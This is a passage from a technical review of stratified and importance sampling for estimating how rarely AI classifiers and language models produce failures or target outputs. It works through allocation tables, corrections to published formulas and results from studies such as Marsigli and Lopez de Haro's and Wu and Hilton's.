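The table compares several ways to divide 10,000 draws.

| Allocation | Bottom 90% | Next 9% | Top 1% | Expected failures | Reduction in variance | Relative error |
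|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 2.3 | 1.02-fold | 66% |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 67 | 6.5-fold | 26% |
| Neyman | 5,157 | 2,306 | 2,537 | 51 | 7.5-fold | 24% |
| Proportional to expected harm | 396 | 793 | 8,811 | 176 | none | 66% |
| Almost all at high scores | 100 | 1,000 | 8,900 | 178 | 3.7-fold increase | 127% |

In simple random sampling, precision depends on how many failures the evaluator sees. When strata are oversampled, that count is a poor guide to precision. The Neyman allocation produces about 51 failures, which would give a relative error of 14% in a random sample, but its actual relative error is 24%. Allocations that find three times as many failures have much larger errors.

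The bottom stratum contains 4% of the harm but contributes 52% of the variance under Neyman allocation. With 5,157 draws there, the chance of finding any failure is about 5%, and a single failure would add 0.000175 to the estimate, more than three quarters of the true rate. Most evaluations will therefore find no failure in that stratum, and their results will look more precise than the method is.

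When every stratum rate is small, the gain from Neyman allocation has a simple form. Let $a_h$ be the share of all harm that comes from stratum h. Then $W_h\sigma_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p\,W_h a_h}$, and the variance falls by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\left(\sum_h \sqrt{W_h a_h}\right)^2}.$$

The gain depends only on how differently harmful and ordinary prompts are spread over the strata, so it does not change with the target rate. If every rate in the example were a hundred times lower, Neyman allocation would still cut the variance about 7.4-fold, but the evaluator would need about a hundred times as many draws for the same relative error.

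The formula also implies a limit on the gain from handling the top strata better. If one stratum has 90% of the traffic and 4% of the harm, the gain cannot exceed 1/(0.9 × 0.04), or about 28-fold, even if the evaluator could measure the other strata perfectly without using any samples.

### The best proposal for a continuous score

An evaluator can also vary the sampling rate smoothly with the score. Hintz and colleagues call the basic method single-index importance sampling. The evaluator draws a score from a proposal density g instead of the deployment density f, picks a random prompt with that score, and multiplies the verdict by the importance weight f/g. The best choice of g follows in three steps:

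1. Because Y² = Y, the weighted verdict has mean p and mean square $\int m(s)\,f(s)^2/g(s)\,ds$.
2. By the same inequality as before, this integral is at least $\left(\int \sqrt{m(s)}\,f(s)\,ds\right)^2$, and it reaches that value when g is proportional to $\sqrt{m(s)}\,f(s)$.
3. The lowest possible variance is therefore $\left(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{m(S)}]^2 - p^2\right)/n$.

If outputs in one score range are harmful a hundred times as often as outputs in another, the evaluator should sample that range ten times as heavily relative to its share of traffic. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports lower error when draws are weighted by the square root of a classifier's score than when they are weighted by its fourth root.

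The square root differs from the usual rule, under which the best proposal is proportional to the outcome times the density, because that rule applies when the outcome is a fixed function of the value drawn. LLorente and Martino (2025) review noisy outcomes as a separate setting in *Optimality in importance sampling*. Hintz and colleagues note that Neddermeyer's earlier method used a proposal proportional to m(s)f(s), and that their own has lower variance.

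For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference is as large as it could be. Putting g = mf/p into the integral in step 1 gives p, so the variance is p(1 − p)/n, the same as for simple random sampling. Sampling from g produces many more failures without making the estimate more precise. This is the continuous version of the table's allocation in proportion to expected harm.

Hintz and colleagues write the weight as f/g in their introduction and proofs, but as g/f where they define their notation. Only f/g gives an unbiased estimate. In the example, with draws in the Neyman proportions, the inverted weight would multiply each top-stratum failure by about 25 instead of 0.04, and the estimate would average about 13% instead of 0.0227%.

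They also combine the method with strata, using quantile blocks of g as O'Neill does. In large samples this removes the variance between scores, which leaves $\int m(1-m)f^2/g\,ds$. The best proposal is then proportional to $\sqrt{m(s)(1-m(s))}\,f(s)$, and the variance is close to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{m(S)(1-m(S))}\Big]^2.$$

This is Neyman allocation with infinitely many strata, and Cannamela and colleagues reached the same limit by that route. (The proposition in which Hintz and colleagues state the variance for general g prints the symbol for the unstratified variance, but the rest of their argument requires the stratified one.)

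The formula fails at scores where harm is certain. There m(1 − m) is zero, so the supposedly best proposal places no draws there, and the estimate omits all the harm at those scores. With the very sharp score described earlier, the estimate would miss 88% of the total. Hintz and colleagues point out this bias and correct it by adding back the probability of the skipped region. An evaluator could do the same only if sure that every prompt in that region leads to harm, so testing a few of them is safer.

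### How much the strata themselves add

In the three-stratum example, the best unstratified proposal gives a variance of 0.00003056/n. Adding strata and adjusting the proposal lowers it by 0.35%, to 0.00003046/n, so nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain comes from oversampling.

The saving from strata is small because they replace m, the failure rate at a given score, with m(1 − m) in the integral, and the two are almost equal when m is at most 2%. For any given proposal distribution, strata cannot reduce the mean square by a larger fraction than the highest failure rate at any score.

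Strata matter more when some scores make failure likely, even if failure is rare overall. Hintz and colleagues tested their method on a model of 1,000 loans, estimating the chance that losses would exceed a given level. Their index, a weighted sum of ten economic factors, predicted the loss well even in the extreme tail. At the highest level, the probability was about 1.1 in 100,000. With 5,000 samples and 1,000 more for calibration, adding strata to the near-optimal proposal narrowed the confidence interval from ±3.2% to ±2.3% of the estimate, cutting the variance by about half.

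Adding strata can also reduce variance a lot when the outcome is common. If half of all prompts fail 90% of the time and the other half fail 10% of the time, adding strata to the best unstratified proposal reduces the variance by 40%.

For a rare harm with a moderate score, the benefits of strata are mostly practical. With strata, the evaluator can fix the number of draws at each level of the score and needs only a rough idea of m(s).

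### Where to put the boundaries

In *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019) conclude that exactly optimal boundaries are hard to find for strata based on a classifier's confidence. They recommend strata of equal probability when the confidence score is unreliable, because these strata are minimax optimal (they do best in the worst case).

That advice suits ordinary error rates better than rare harms. If the evaluator in the example used ten equal strata, the top one would mix the 1% of prompts that fail 2% of the time with the 9% that fail far less often. Even with Neyman allocation, the gain would drop from 7.5-fold to 4.0-fold, or to 2.7-fold with five equal strata.

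Other rules set the strata from the distribution of the scores. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) describes a standard one, which adds up the square root of the score's density and cuts the running total into equal intervals. The paper also tries a cube-root version and several clustering methods. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), on evaluation when one class is extremely rare, lists the square-root rule and a geometric one. These rules need no labels, but without labels they cannot detect where the failure rate rises. The square-root rule's strata also change if the evaluator rescales the score, for instance from a probability to its logarithm, whereas quantile strata stay the same.

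Cannamela and colleagues show that for a nearly perfect score with two strata, the best top stratum contains the same share of inputs as the event itself. In the example, that would be the top 0.0227% of prompts. With an imperfect score, the failures are spread more widely, so several cuts are needed. In their artificial test with 2,000 runs, random sampling had a standard deviation of 0.33. Using two strata, cut at the 95th percentile, and an estimated optimal allocation reduced it to 0.28. Adding a cut at the 85th percentile reduced it to 0.12.

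*The tail wags the distribution* (Chakroborty and Shields, 2025) presents tail stratified sampling, a method for estimating how often structures fail. The method divides the possible inputs into coarse strata, then repeatedly subdivides the part where failures are expected. It adds up the strata's contributions, whereas subset simulation, a common alternative, multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities. Chakroborty and Shields note that subset simulation can miss whole regions of failure and that its variance grows with the number of steps. For a harm score, the equivalent of tail stratified sampling would be to cut at the 90th, 99th, 99.9th and perhaps 99.99th percentiles.

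Each further cut helps only if the prompts on either side of it fail at different rates. Suppose that in the example, the top-scoring 0.1% of prompts failed 15.5% of the time and the next 0.9% failed 0.5% of the time. A cut between them would raise the gain from 7.5-fold to 8.7-fold. A cut within the bottom 90% could help as much. If the lowest-scoring 50% of all prompts failed one time in a million, separating them from the next 40% would raise the gain to 9.0-fold. An evaluator would struggle to verify such a difference, though, because failures at those scores are so rare.

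The subtitle of Chakroborty and Shields's paper recommends sampling only the tails. In the example, skipping the bottom 90% would reduce the total relative error with 10,000 draws from 24% to about 12%, including the undetectable 4% bias. But if the bottom stratum's failure rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the bias would be 29%.

### Learning the stratum rates

Neyman allocation depends on the stratum rates, which the evaluation is meant to measure. The usual solution is to test a few prompts from each stratum in a pilot, estimate the standard deviations, and divide the remaining draws as if the estimates were exact.

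Using a pilot to set the allocation often goes wrong for rare harms. Suppose the evaluator in the example spends 3,000 of the 10,000 draws on a pilot, with 1,000 in each stratum. There is an 81% chance that neither of the two lower strata produces a failure. Their estimated standard deviations are then zero, so the formula assigns all 7,000 remaining draws to the top 1%. A fixed allocation with the same totals (1,000, 1,000 and 8,000) has a relative error of 44%, compared with 26% for equal allocation, which needs no pilot.

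*When and How to Pilot* (2026) finds the same weakness in experiments with two treatment groups, where researchers use a pilot to decide how many people to assign to each group. The loss comes from relying on a variance estimate that happens to be near zero. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) proves that an allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than an equal split when the groups have similar variances, or when the outcome has high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values account for much of its variance.

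The strata in the example have very different variances, which favours Neyman allocation. But the kurtosis of a rare yes-or-no outcome is about one divided by its rate, so it is about 100,000 in the bottom stratum, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Cai and Rafi's version of the rule splits the sample equally if either estimated variance is zero. Applied to the three strata, it would do so at least 99% of the time, which is a good result here.

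Other methods keep updating their estimates as the verdicts come in. If the standard deviations were known, the evaluator could reach the best allocation by always drawing next from the stratum with the largest value of $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/(n_h(n_h+1))$, the amount by which one more draw would reduce the variance. With estimated standard deviations, this greedy rule can stop sampling a stratum too early. Morikawa and colleagues instead draw a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution that reflects the uncertainty about it, then apply the rule to those values. A stratum with few draws will therefore sometimes get a high value and be sampled again.

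In a simulated population with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%, the method's mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the minimum, which Neyman allocation achieves with known variances. Equal allocation had 1.4 to 1.5 times the minimum, an allocation based on a tiny pilot had 3.8 to 38 times, and the greedy rule had 4.7 to 79 times.

The pattern was similar on CivilComments, a public set of online comments, which was divided into fifths by a classifier's confidence. The pilot-based allocation's error was 1.3 times the achievable minimum with 100 labels and 15.7 times with 2,000. This is probably because a stratum gets no more draws if its first few labels all agree, so its error stays the same while the minimum keeps falling.

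Yu and colleagues take a more cautious approach, adding a bonus to each stratum's estimated variance and shrinking the bonus as the stratum gets more draws. They prove that the extra variance from having to learn the strata's variances falls almost as fast as 1/n². Their method beat uniform sampling and the greedy rule in simulations with stratum accuracies between 20% and 90%. It is less suited to rare harms, because the bonus can outweigh any real difference between strata. With 10,000 draws in total, 1,000 of them in one stratum, and the constant in their formula set to 1, the bonus is about 0.096, while the true variance in the example's bottom stratum is 0.00001.

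When the target is a probability, Hintz and colleagues estimate m(s) by fitting a logistic regression to the pilot results. The regression pools information across scores and gives a smooth curve that is never exactly zero. But at low scores, the fitted rate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on observed failures.

A rough guess of each stratum's rate may be enough, because the allocation depends only on the square root of each rate. If the evaluator in the example guessed the bottom stratum's rate ten times too high or too low, and the other two correctly, the gain would still be 5.4-fold. The evaluator could make guesses that accurate from an earlier model version's results, without running any new tests.

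### Limiting the damage from a wrong proposal

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance, as with some of O'Neill's pairs of distributions. The variance of a stratified test can be very large, but it is finite as long as every stratum gets some draws, because no importance weight can then exceed the largest $W_h/(n_h/n)$.

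In the last allocation in the table, an evaluator who is confident in the score takes only 100 draws, 1% of the total, from the bottom 90% of prompts. The relative error is 127%, almost twice the error from ignoring the score. In 999 evaluations out of 1,000, those 100 draws produce no failure, and the estimate looks precise but is slightly too low. In the remaining one, a single failure adds 0.009 to the estimate, which is about forty times the true rate.

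An uninformative score causes a smaller loss. Cannamela and colleagues show that if the score is unrelated to the outcome, taking half of the runs from a small upper tail gives about double the variance of random sampling. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that on real image-classification tasks, Neyman allocation based on another model's predictions sometimes did worse than the baseline. Proportional allocation was steadier but never matched Neyman allocation's largest gains. Neyman allocation improved on the baseline every time when the predictions were fitted to validation data from the same distribution as the test data.

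The remedy is a minimum share for every stratum. Suppose each stratum gets at least a fraction λ of its proportional share, so that $n_h \ge \lambda W_h n$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{strat}}) \le \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2 \le \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda n}.$$

With λ at one half, the variance can never be more than twice that of simple random sampling, however misleading the score.

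This protection can require very little loss of precision. In the example, if the pool contained enough high-scoring prompts, the evaluator could allocate half of the draws in proportion to the stratum weights and split the other half equally between the top two strata, giving totals of 4,500, 2,950 and 2,550. The variance would fall 7.3-fold, almost as much as under Neyman allocation, without any estimate of the stratum rates. If the score were uninformative, the variance would be 1.8 times that of random sampling.

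Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas for a different reason. Allocating tests to minimise the error of the overall average can leave few for a small or low-variance group, even if failures in that group matter for safety.

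## Tests of stratified importance sampling on deployed classifiers and code models

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Lupo Marsigli and Angel Lopez de Haro of Amazon combine strata with importance weights and test the method on real classifiers. They consider an operator who wants to know how often a deployed classifier is wrong but can check only a small batch of its predictions. A wrong prediction here corresponds to a harmful output, and the person who supplies the correct label corresponds to the judge.

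### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the pool into strata, and let $W_h$ be the share of items in stratum h.
2. Give stratum h a number of labels proportional to its size, $n_h = nW_h$ rounded down.
3. Within each stratum, draw items with probability $q_h(x)$ proportional to $s(x)^\alpha$. The score s(x) is typically the classifier's uncertainty about its prediction, and the power α sets how strongly the draws favour high scores.
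4. Label the items drawn, and compute

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h \,\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h} w_h(x_i)\,Y_i, \qquad w_h(x) = \frac{1/N_h}{q_h(x)},$$

where $N_h$ is the number of items in stratum h. With α at one half, an item with a score of 0.16 is four times as likely to be drawn as one in the same stratum with a score of 0.01. With α at one quarter, it is twice as likely.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro chose proportional over Neyman allocation because nobody knows the stratum variances before labelling. Their method oversamples likely errors within each stratum but doesn't oversample any stratum as a whole. O'Neill's quantile-stratified importance sampling differs here because its blocks follow the proposal distribution.

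### When the combination helps

For comparison, plain importance sampling uses the same score and power but draws from the whole pool at once. Let $Q_h$ be the share of its draws that land in stratum h. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro state that the combined method has an error no higher than importance sampling's exactly when

$$\sum_h (Q_h - W_h)\,T_h + \mathrm{Var}_{h\sim Q}(p_h) \ge 0,$$

where $T_h$ is the variance of a weighted verdict within stratum h under importance sampling. The sum captures how the two methods spread their draws over the strata. The other term is the variation between strata, which a fixed allocation removes.

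This formula contains a mistake. The proof assumes that, under importance sampling, the weighted verdicts in stratum h average $p_h$. In fact they average $W_h p_h/Q_h$, because the weights also correct for how often importance sampling visits the stratum. Let $V_h$ be the variance of $w_h(x)Y$ within stratum h. Importance sampling then has variance $\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_h W_h^2V_h/Q_h + \mathrm{Var}_{h\sim Q}(W_hp_h/Q_h)\right]$, and the combined method has $\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_hV_h$. Subtracting gives the correct condition:

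$$\sum_h W_h\left(\frac{W_h}{Q_h}-1\right)V_h + \mathrm{Var}_{h\sim Q}\!\left(\frac{W_h p_h}{Q_h}\right) \ge 0.$$

The correction reverses the effect of oversampling. When importance sampling gives a stratum more than its proportional share of samples, that stratum's term in the sum is negative, which counts against the combined method.

The three-stratum example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose importance sampling sends draws to the strata in the Neyman proportions, and every prompt within a stratum is equally likely to be drawn. The sum is then −0.000193, while the variation between strata contributes only 0.0000001. The combined method has 7.3 times the variance of importance sampling. (The printed formula would put the combined method ahead by 0.000075/n. That is more than importance sampling's whole variance of 0.000031/n, so the combined method's variance would have to be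 negative.)

An evaluator can avoid this loss by giving each stratum $nQ_h$ draws, the number it would receive on average under importance sampling. The sum is then zero and the remaining term cannot be negative, so, apart from rounding, stratifying this way never makes importance sampling worse.

The other comparison is with stratified sampling that has the same proportional allocation but draws at random inside each stratum. The combined method wins when its variance within strata is lower on average:

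$$\sum_h W_h\big[\mathrm{Var}_{q_h}(w_h Y) - \mathrm{Var}_{h}(Y)\big] < 0,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_h$ is the variance under random draws within the stratum. It can lose in some strata as long as it gains more in others.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this condition holds exactly when the average importance weight of the errors in the pool is below 1. Both kinds of draw have mean $p_h$, so their variances differ only through the mean squares, and the mean square of $w_hY$ under $q_h$ equals the mean of $w_hY$ under random draws. A few confident mistakes can push the average weight above 1. If 95% of errors had a weight of 0.1 and the other 5% had a weight of 20, the average would be 1.095, and the weighting would increase the variance.

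Both conditions depend on where the errors are, so evaluators cannot check either one before labelling. The conditions explain results after labelling, but they do not guarantee an improvement on a new dataset.

### Results on six datasets

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro simulated monitoring on six datasets whose labels were already known, repeating each test 250 to 1,000 times. The table gives their main results as efficiencies, where efficiency is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the method. An efficiency of 2 means the method needs half as many labels for the same precision.

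| Dataset | Items | Error rate | Errors in pool | Labels | Strata alone | Importance sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 285 | 2.46% | 7 | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (pen strokes) | 899 | 3.78% | 34 | 40 | | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits (pen strokes) | 899 | 3.78% | 34 | 80 | | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| MNIST (digit images) | 10,000 | 0.99% | 99 | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
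| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 18.83% | 1,883 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 18.88% | 5,664 | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary | 342,035 | 0.44% | about 1,500 | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 342,035 | 0.44% | about 1,500 | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The largest gains came on the two datasets with the lowest error rates. On MNIST, nearly all of the gain came from importance weights. The strata there were the ten predicted digits, and the predicted digit was evidently a poor indicator of whether the classifier was right. Stratification can help much more when the strata group inputs by their chance of error. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* reports gains of up to 10-fold on image datasets, with strata made by clustering predictions of the model's performance.

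On the proprietary data, stratification alone gave an efficiency of about 2.5. Under proportional allocation, this means the strata explained about 60% of the variance. By the formula for the explained share, a typical error must then have been in a stratum where about 60% of the predictions were wrong. The strata combined the predicted class with the model version, so some combination of the two probably came close to identifying errors on its own.

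Some of the other gains are less reliable than they appear. With a fixed proposal and fixed strata, every method's variance falls as 1/n, so its efficiency should be about the same at every budget. On the credit data, however, the combined method's efficiency averaged 1.09 over eight budgets and ranged from 0.87 to the 1.42 shown in the table. The breast cancer result depends on only seven errors.

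The study also tested two methods that adapt as labels arrive. *FILA* (2022), by Guan and Koudas, moves labels between strata. On MNIST at 100 labels it had an efficiency of 1.02, as one would expect if the strata hardly differ. Adaptive importance sampling, from *Needle in a Haystack*, changes the proposal instead:

1. Start with a proposal computed from the classifier's scores.
2. Draw a small batch, label it, and record each item's importance weight at the time of the draw.
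3. Update the estimated chance of each label in every band of scores. The bands form a tree, so a label in one band also shifts the estimates for its neighbours.
4. Compute a new proposal from these estimates, with a floor that keeps every relevant item possible, and repeat.

On MNIST, the adaptive method reached an efficiency of 10.31 at 100 labels and 12.82 at 1,400, compared with 8.97 and 9.27 for the combined method with α = ¼. With α = ½, the combined method reached 14.36 at 100 labels, and importance sampling without strata reached 12.56. Both stayed ahead of the adaptive method at every budget up to 600 labels, the largest for which the study reports results with that power. Choosing a better power mattered more than adding strata or adapting, although an evaluator would have to choose it without seeing the labels.

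### Why the combined method sometimes loses

The Digits result fits the corrected condition. The strata and the proposal both came partly from the classifier's confidence. Plain importance sampling could send most of its draws to the least confident predictions, whereas proportional allocation fixed how many draws each confidence band would get. On the breast cancer data, the strata also depended partly on the score, but the proposal matched the errors poorly and did worse than random sampling. Proportional allocation helped here because it limited how far a bad proposal could shift the draws.

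The size of the Digits loss is uncertain because the gap between 3.44 and 2.20 is about 2.2 standard errors. In another test with 80 labels, importance sampling again did better, 1.65 to 1.13, but the study reports the same mean squared error for both methods.

On the proprietary data, the combined method did worse than importance sampling at 2,500 labels, but the difference is small relative to the standard errors (0.92 for the combined method and 0.53 for importance sampling). The gap was clearer at 1,750 labels, where the combined method had an efficiency of 4.38 and importance sampling 5.96. Averaged over all ten budgets, the combined method had the higher efficiency, 5.5 compared with 4.6. The results probably fluctuate because a few runs contained an error with a very large weight.

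On this dataset, the combined method with α = ¼ outperformed importance sampling at every budget and was 1.6 times as efficient on average. With α = ½, the average efficiency ratio fell to 1.2. A higher α makes importance sampling favour error-rich strata more strongly, and the combined method loses this part of the gain because it uses proportional allocation.

### Language models for code

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling designs. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared a wider range on language models that classify code, to test whether earlier findings on image models, including those in *DeepSample*, would hold. They covered 17 fine-tuned models and three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, finding security vulnerabilities, and spotting technical debt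 (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain).

The researchers tested 13 designs with budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, repeating each test 30 times. Twelve of the designs use a score, and the researchers tried each of these with seven scores. Some scores measure the model's uncertainty, while others measure how unusual an input's internal representation is compared with the training data.

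The table gives the typical error of the estimated accuracy at 200 labels, in percentage points, for seven of the designs. Each range runs from the best score to the worst.

| Design | Same function | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| k-centre strata | 1.9–2.3 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.8–3.3 |
| D² strata | 2.0–2.4 | 2.2–3.2 | 3.1–3.4 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 1.9–5.7 | 2.2–7.4 | 2.9–5.9 |
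| Draws proportional to the score | 2.2–2.7 | 3.0–3.5 | 3.1–3.9 |
| Rao–Hartley–Cochran sampling | 8.5–11.3 | 6.1–13.2 | 12.5–16.7 |
| Pivotal sampling | 11.6–18.9 | 22.2–26.0 | 15.9–32.7 |

Strata built by the k-centre and D² methods gave the best estimates overall. In the k-centre method, the evaluator picks one score as a centre, then repeatedly adds the score farthest from all the existing centres. Each item then joins its nearest centre. The D² method works in the same way, except that the evaluator chooses the centres partly at random. Both methods spread the strata over the range of the score, so a few extreme scores can form their own stratum, whereas quantile strata hold equal or chosen shares of the items.

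Neither design found many more failures than random sampling, which suggests that their draws were close to proportional. Even with the best score for each task, k-centre strata cut the squared error only by factors of about 1.7, 2.6 and 1.5. These models fail on 1% to 58% of inputs, so oversampling helps less than it does for a rare harm.

Sampling in proportion to the score did about as well as random sampling, as theory predicts for a yes-or-no outcome when the score is proportional to the failure rate. Neyman allocation did well with some scores and badly with others. Asgari and colleagues say they never used labels to guide the selection, so the standard deviations used for this allocation presumably came from the scores and may have poorly reflected how much the verdicts varied.

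The last two rows of the table are harder to believe. Rao–Hartley–Cochran sampling splits the pool into n random groups and draws one item from each with probability proportional to its score. Guerriero and colleagues expect designs that never draw an item twice to be more efficient, and this one should be at least as precise as drawing from the whole pool with the same probabilities. Yet its error was two to five times as large. Pivotal sampling should find about as many failures as systematic sampling, which was also in the study, because each item's chance of inclusion is meant to be nearly the same under both designs. But on technical debt with confidence as the score, pivotal sampling found 71 failures and systematic sampling found 101. A fault in the implementation seems more likely than a weakness in the designs.

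The test closest to a rare-failure case used a model that compares pairs of code fragments and is wrong 1% of the time. With 200 labels, k-centre strata based on confidence gave a typical error of 0.5 percentage points, which is still half the failure rate. The formula for random sampling gives a typical error of 0.7 points.

### What carries over to rarer failures

The lowest error rate in the Amazon study, 1 in 227 on the proprietary data, is about twenty times the target rate in the three-stratum example. But a random sample of 500 items from that data contains 2.2 errors on average, almost the same as 10,000 draws in the example. At that sample size, the combined method cut the relative error from about 66% to 26%, so the study covers the case where random sampling finds only two or three failures.

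The gain from oversampling does not depend on the target rate, so it should carry over to lower rates if the score separates failures from other items equally well. The gain from stratification under proportional allocation is less likely to carry over, because on the proprietary data it came from strata in which most predictions were wrong, whereas in the example even the top stratum has a failure rate of only 2%. An evaluator of rare harms who used the Amazon algorithm with quantile strata of the harm score would therefore lose most of the gain from oversampling, which is the larger of the two, and keep the gain from stratification. Strata unrelated to the score, such as the language of the prompt, would preserve more of the gain from oversampling.

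Small strata are also a problem. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merge strata with less than 0.5% of the items, but the top 0.1% of scores may contain most instances of a rare harm. Without merging, a stratum that small would get no labels from a budget of 500, because the algorithm rounds its share of 0.5 labels down to zero.

The scores also differ. A deployed classifier has already produced a prediction for every item in the pool, so its uncertainty is available without running it again. An evaluator who has not yet run the system on the prompts must predict harm from the prompts alone, which may be much harder.

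Marchant and Rubinstein (2017) provide some evidence at lower error rates in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, which studies classifiers that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The precision and recall they report imply error rates of about 1 in 1,800 for a set of product listings, 1 in 17,000 for restaurants and 1 in 27,000 for research papers. They estimated the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, and found that stratified sampling with 30 strata and proportional allocation did little better than random sampling. They attribute this to the lack of oversampling.

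*Needle in a Haystack* uses the same three pools to estimate accuracy. In all three, both fixed and adaptive importance sampling improved on random and proportional stratified sampling by a factor of ten or more, which supports the view that oversampling still works when errors are very rare. But on the research papers pool, which contains only two errors, random sampling with 1,000 labels has a relative error of about 520%. A tenfold cut in squared error would reduce that to about 160%, which is worse than the 100% error from always reporting zero. On the product listings, the same cut would reduce the relative error from 134% to 42%.

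Adapting the proposal also takes many labels. In one run on the product listings, Marchant and Rubinstein found that the estimated match probabilities stabilized after about 4,000 labels, but the proposal did not reach its best form until about 8,500. Both of their studies also used fixed labels, so each item needed only one check, but a language model that samples its answers can get a different label each time. *Needle in a Haystack* includes a version of the adaptive method for labels that vary, but does not test that version in its experiments.

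## Importance sampling when the probability of every prompt can be computed

Researchers who choose the prompt distribution can calculate D(x), so they can use importance sampling in its general form. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four ways to estimate how often a small language model produces a given output, using prompts drawn from distributions with exactly known probabilities.

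### The task

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each one reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number called a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens that could come next. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so a given prompt always gets the same output, and the only randomness is in which prompt is drawn. The target rate p is the probability that a random prompt makes the model output a chosen target token.

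The eight prompt distributions include hexadecimal strings, random English words and scraps of Python code ending in a colon. Each prompt has 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts to get reference rates. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 model calls. With 65,536 random prompts, the chance of seeing a target at least once is 48% if its rate is 1 in 100,000, and about 1 in 15,000 if its rate is 1 in a billion.

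### Two importance samplers

The prompt determines the output, so by the usual rule the best proposal is D restricted to the prompts that trigger the target. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton describes the practical aim as making all triggering prompts more likely by the same factor. A proposal that concentrates on a few triggering prompts gives the others very large weights.

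The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities:

1. Start with the original distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw 256 prompts from the proposal, run the model, and record the weighted share that trigger the target.
3. Compute the gradient of the target's logit for each prompt. This approximates how much the logit would rise if a different token stood at a given position.
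4. Average the gradients into a score $s_i(x_i)$ for each token at each position, giving older batches less weight.
5. Set the new proposal to $q_i(x_i) \propto D_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$, where the temperature T controls how strongly it favours high scores, and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the average of the 256 batch estimates. A prompt's weight is the product of $D_i/q_i$ over its tokens, so small changes in token probabilities compound. If the proposal makes each of 30 tokens 1.5 times as likely, the prompt's weight is about 1/190,000.

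A proposal that samples each token independently cannot capture interactions between tokens, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, therefore uses a proposal over whole prompts, $q(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit. Sampling directly from $q$ is infeasible because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible prompt, so the method takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the long-run frequency of each prompt proportional to $q(x)$. The rule uses the ratio of the two prompts' probabilities, in which the normalising constant cancels.

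Wu and Hilton estimate the normalising constant from the same draws. Putting their formula for it into the importance-sampling estimate gives

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}\,Y_j}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}},$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if prompt j triggers the target. The estimate is the triggering prompts' share of the total weight. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the importance weight upside down, but the formula in the text is right.)

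Both samplers return zero if none of their prompts triggers the target.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random prompts and extrapolate from its activations, the numbers it computes internally, so they do not need to find a triggering prompt.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits in a final linear step:

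1. Record these activations for n random prompts, and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the shortest move away from the average activation that would make the model output the target.
3. Split each prompt's activations into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

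As a simplified example, suppose the target appears when a + b reaches 6, and three prompts give the pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None of these prompts triggers the target, but combining a from the first with b from the second does. That is one of nine possible combinations, so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 prompts there are 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting method can count those that trigger the target without checking each one.

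The method assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. It works best when both parts contribute equally to the event. In an idealised case with normal distributions and equal contributions, it needs about $1/\sqrt p$ prompts instead of 1/p, or 32,000 instead of a billion for the rarest targets. If only one part matters, it has no advantage over random sampling. Wu and Hilton found that using more than the standard number of prompts helped at first, but accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They attribute this plateau to the independence assumption.

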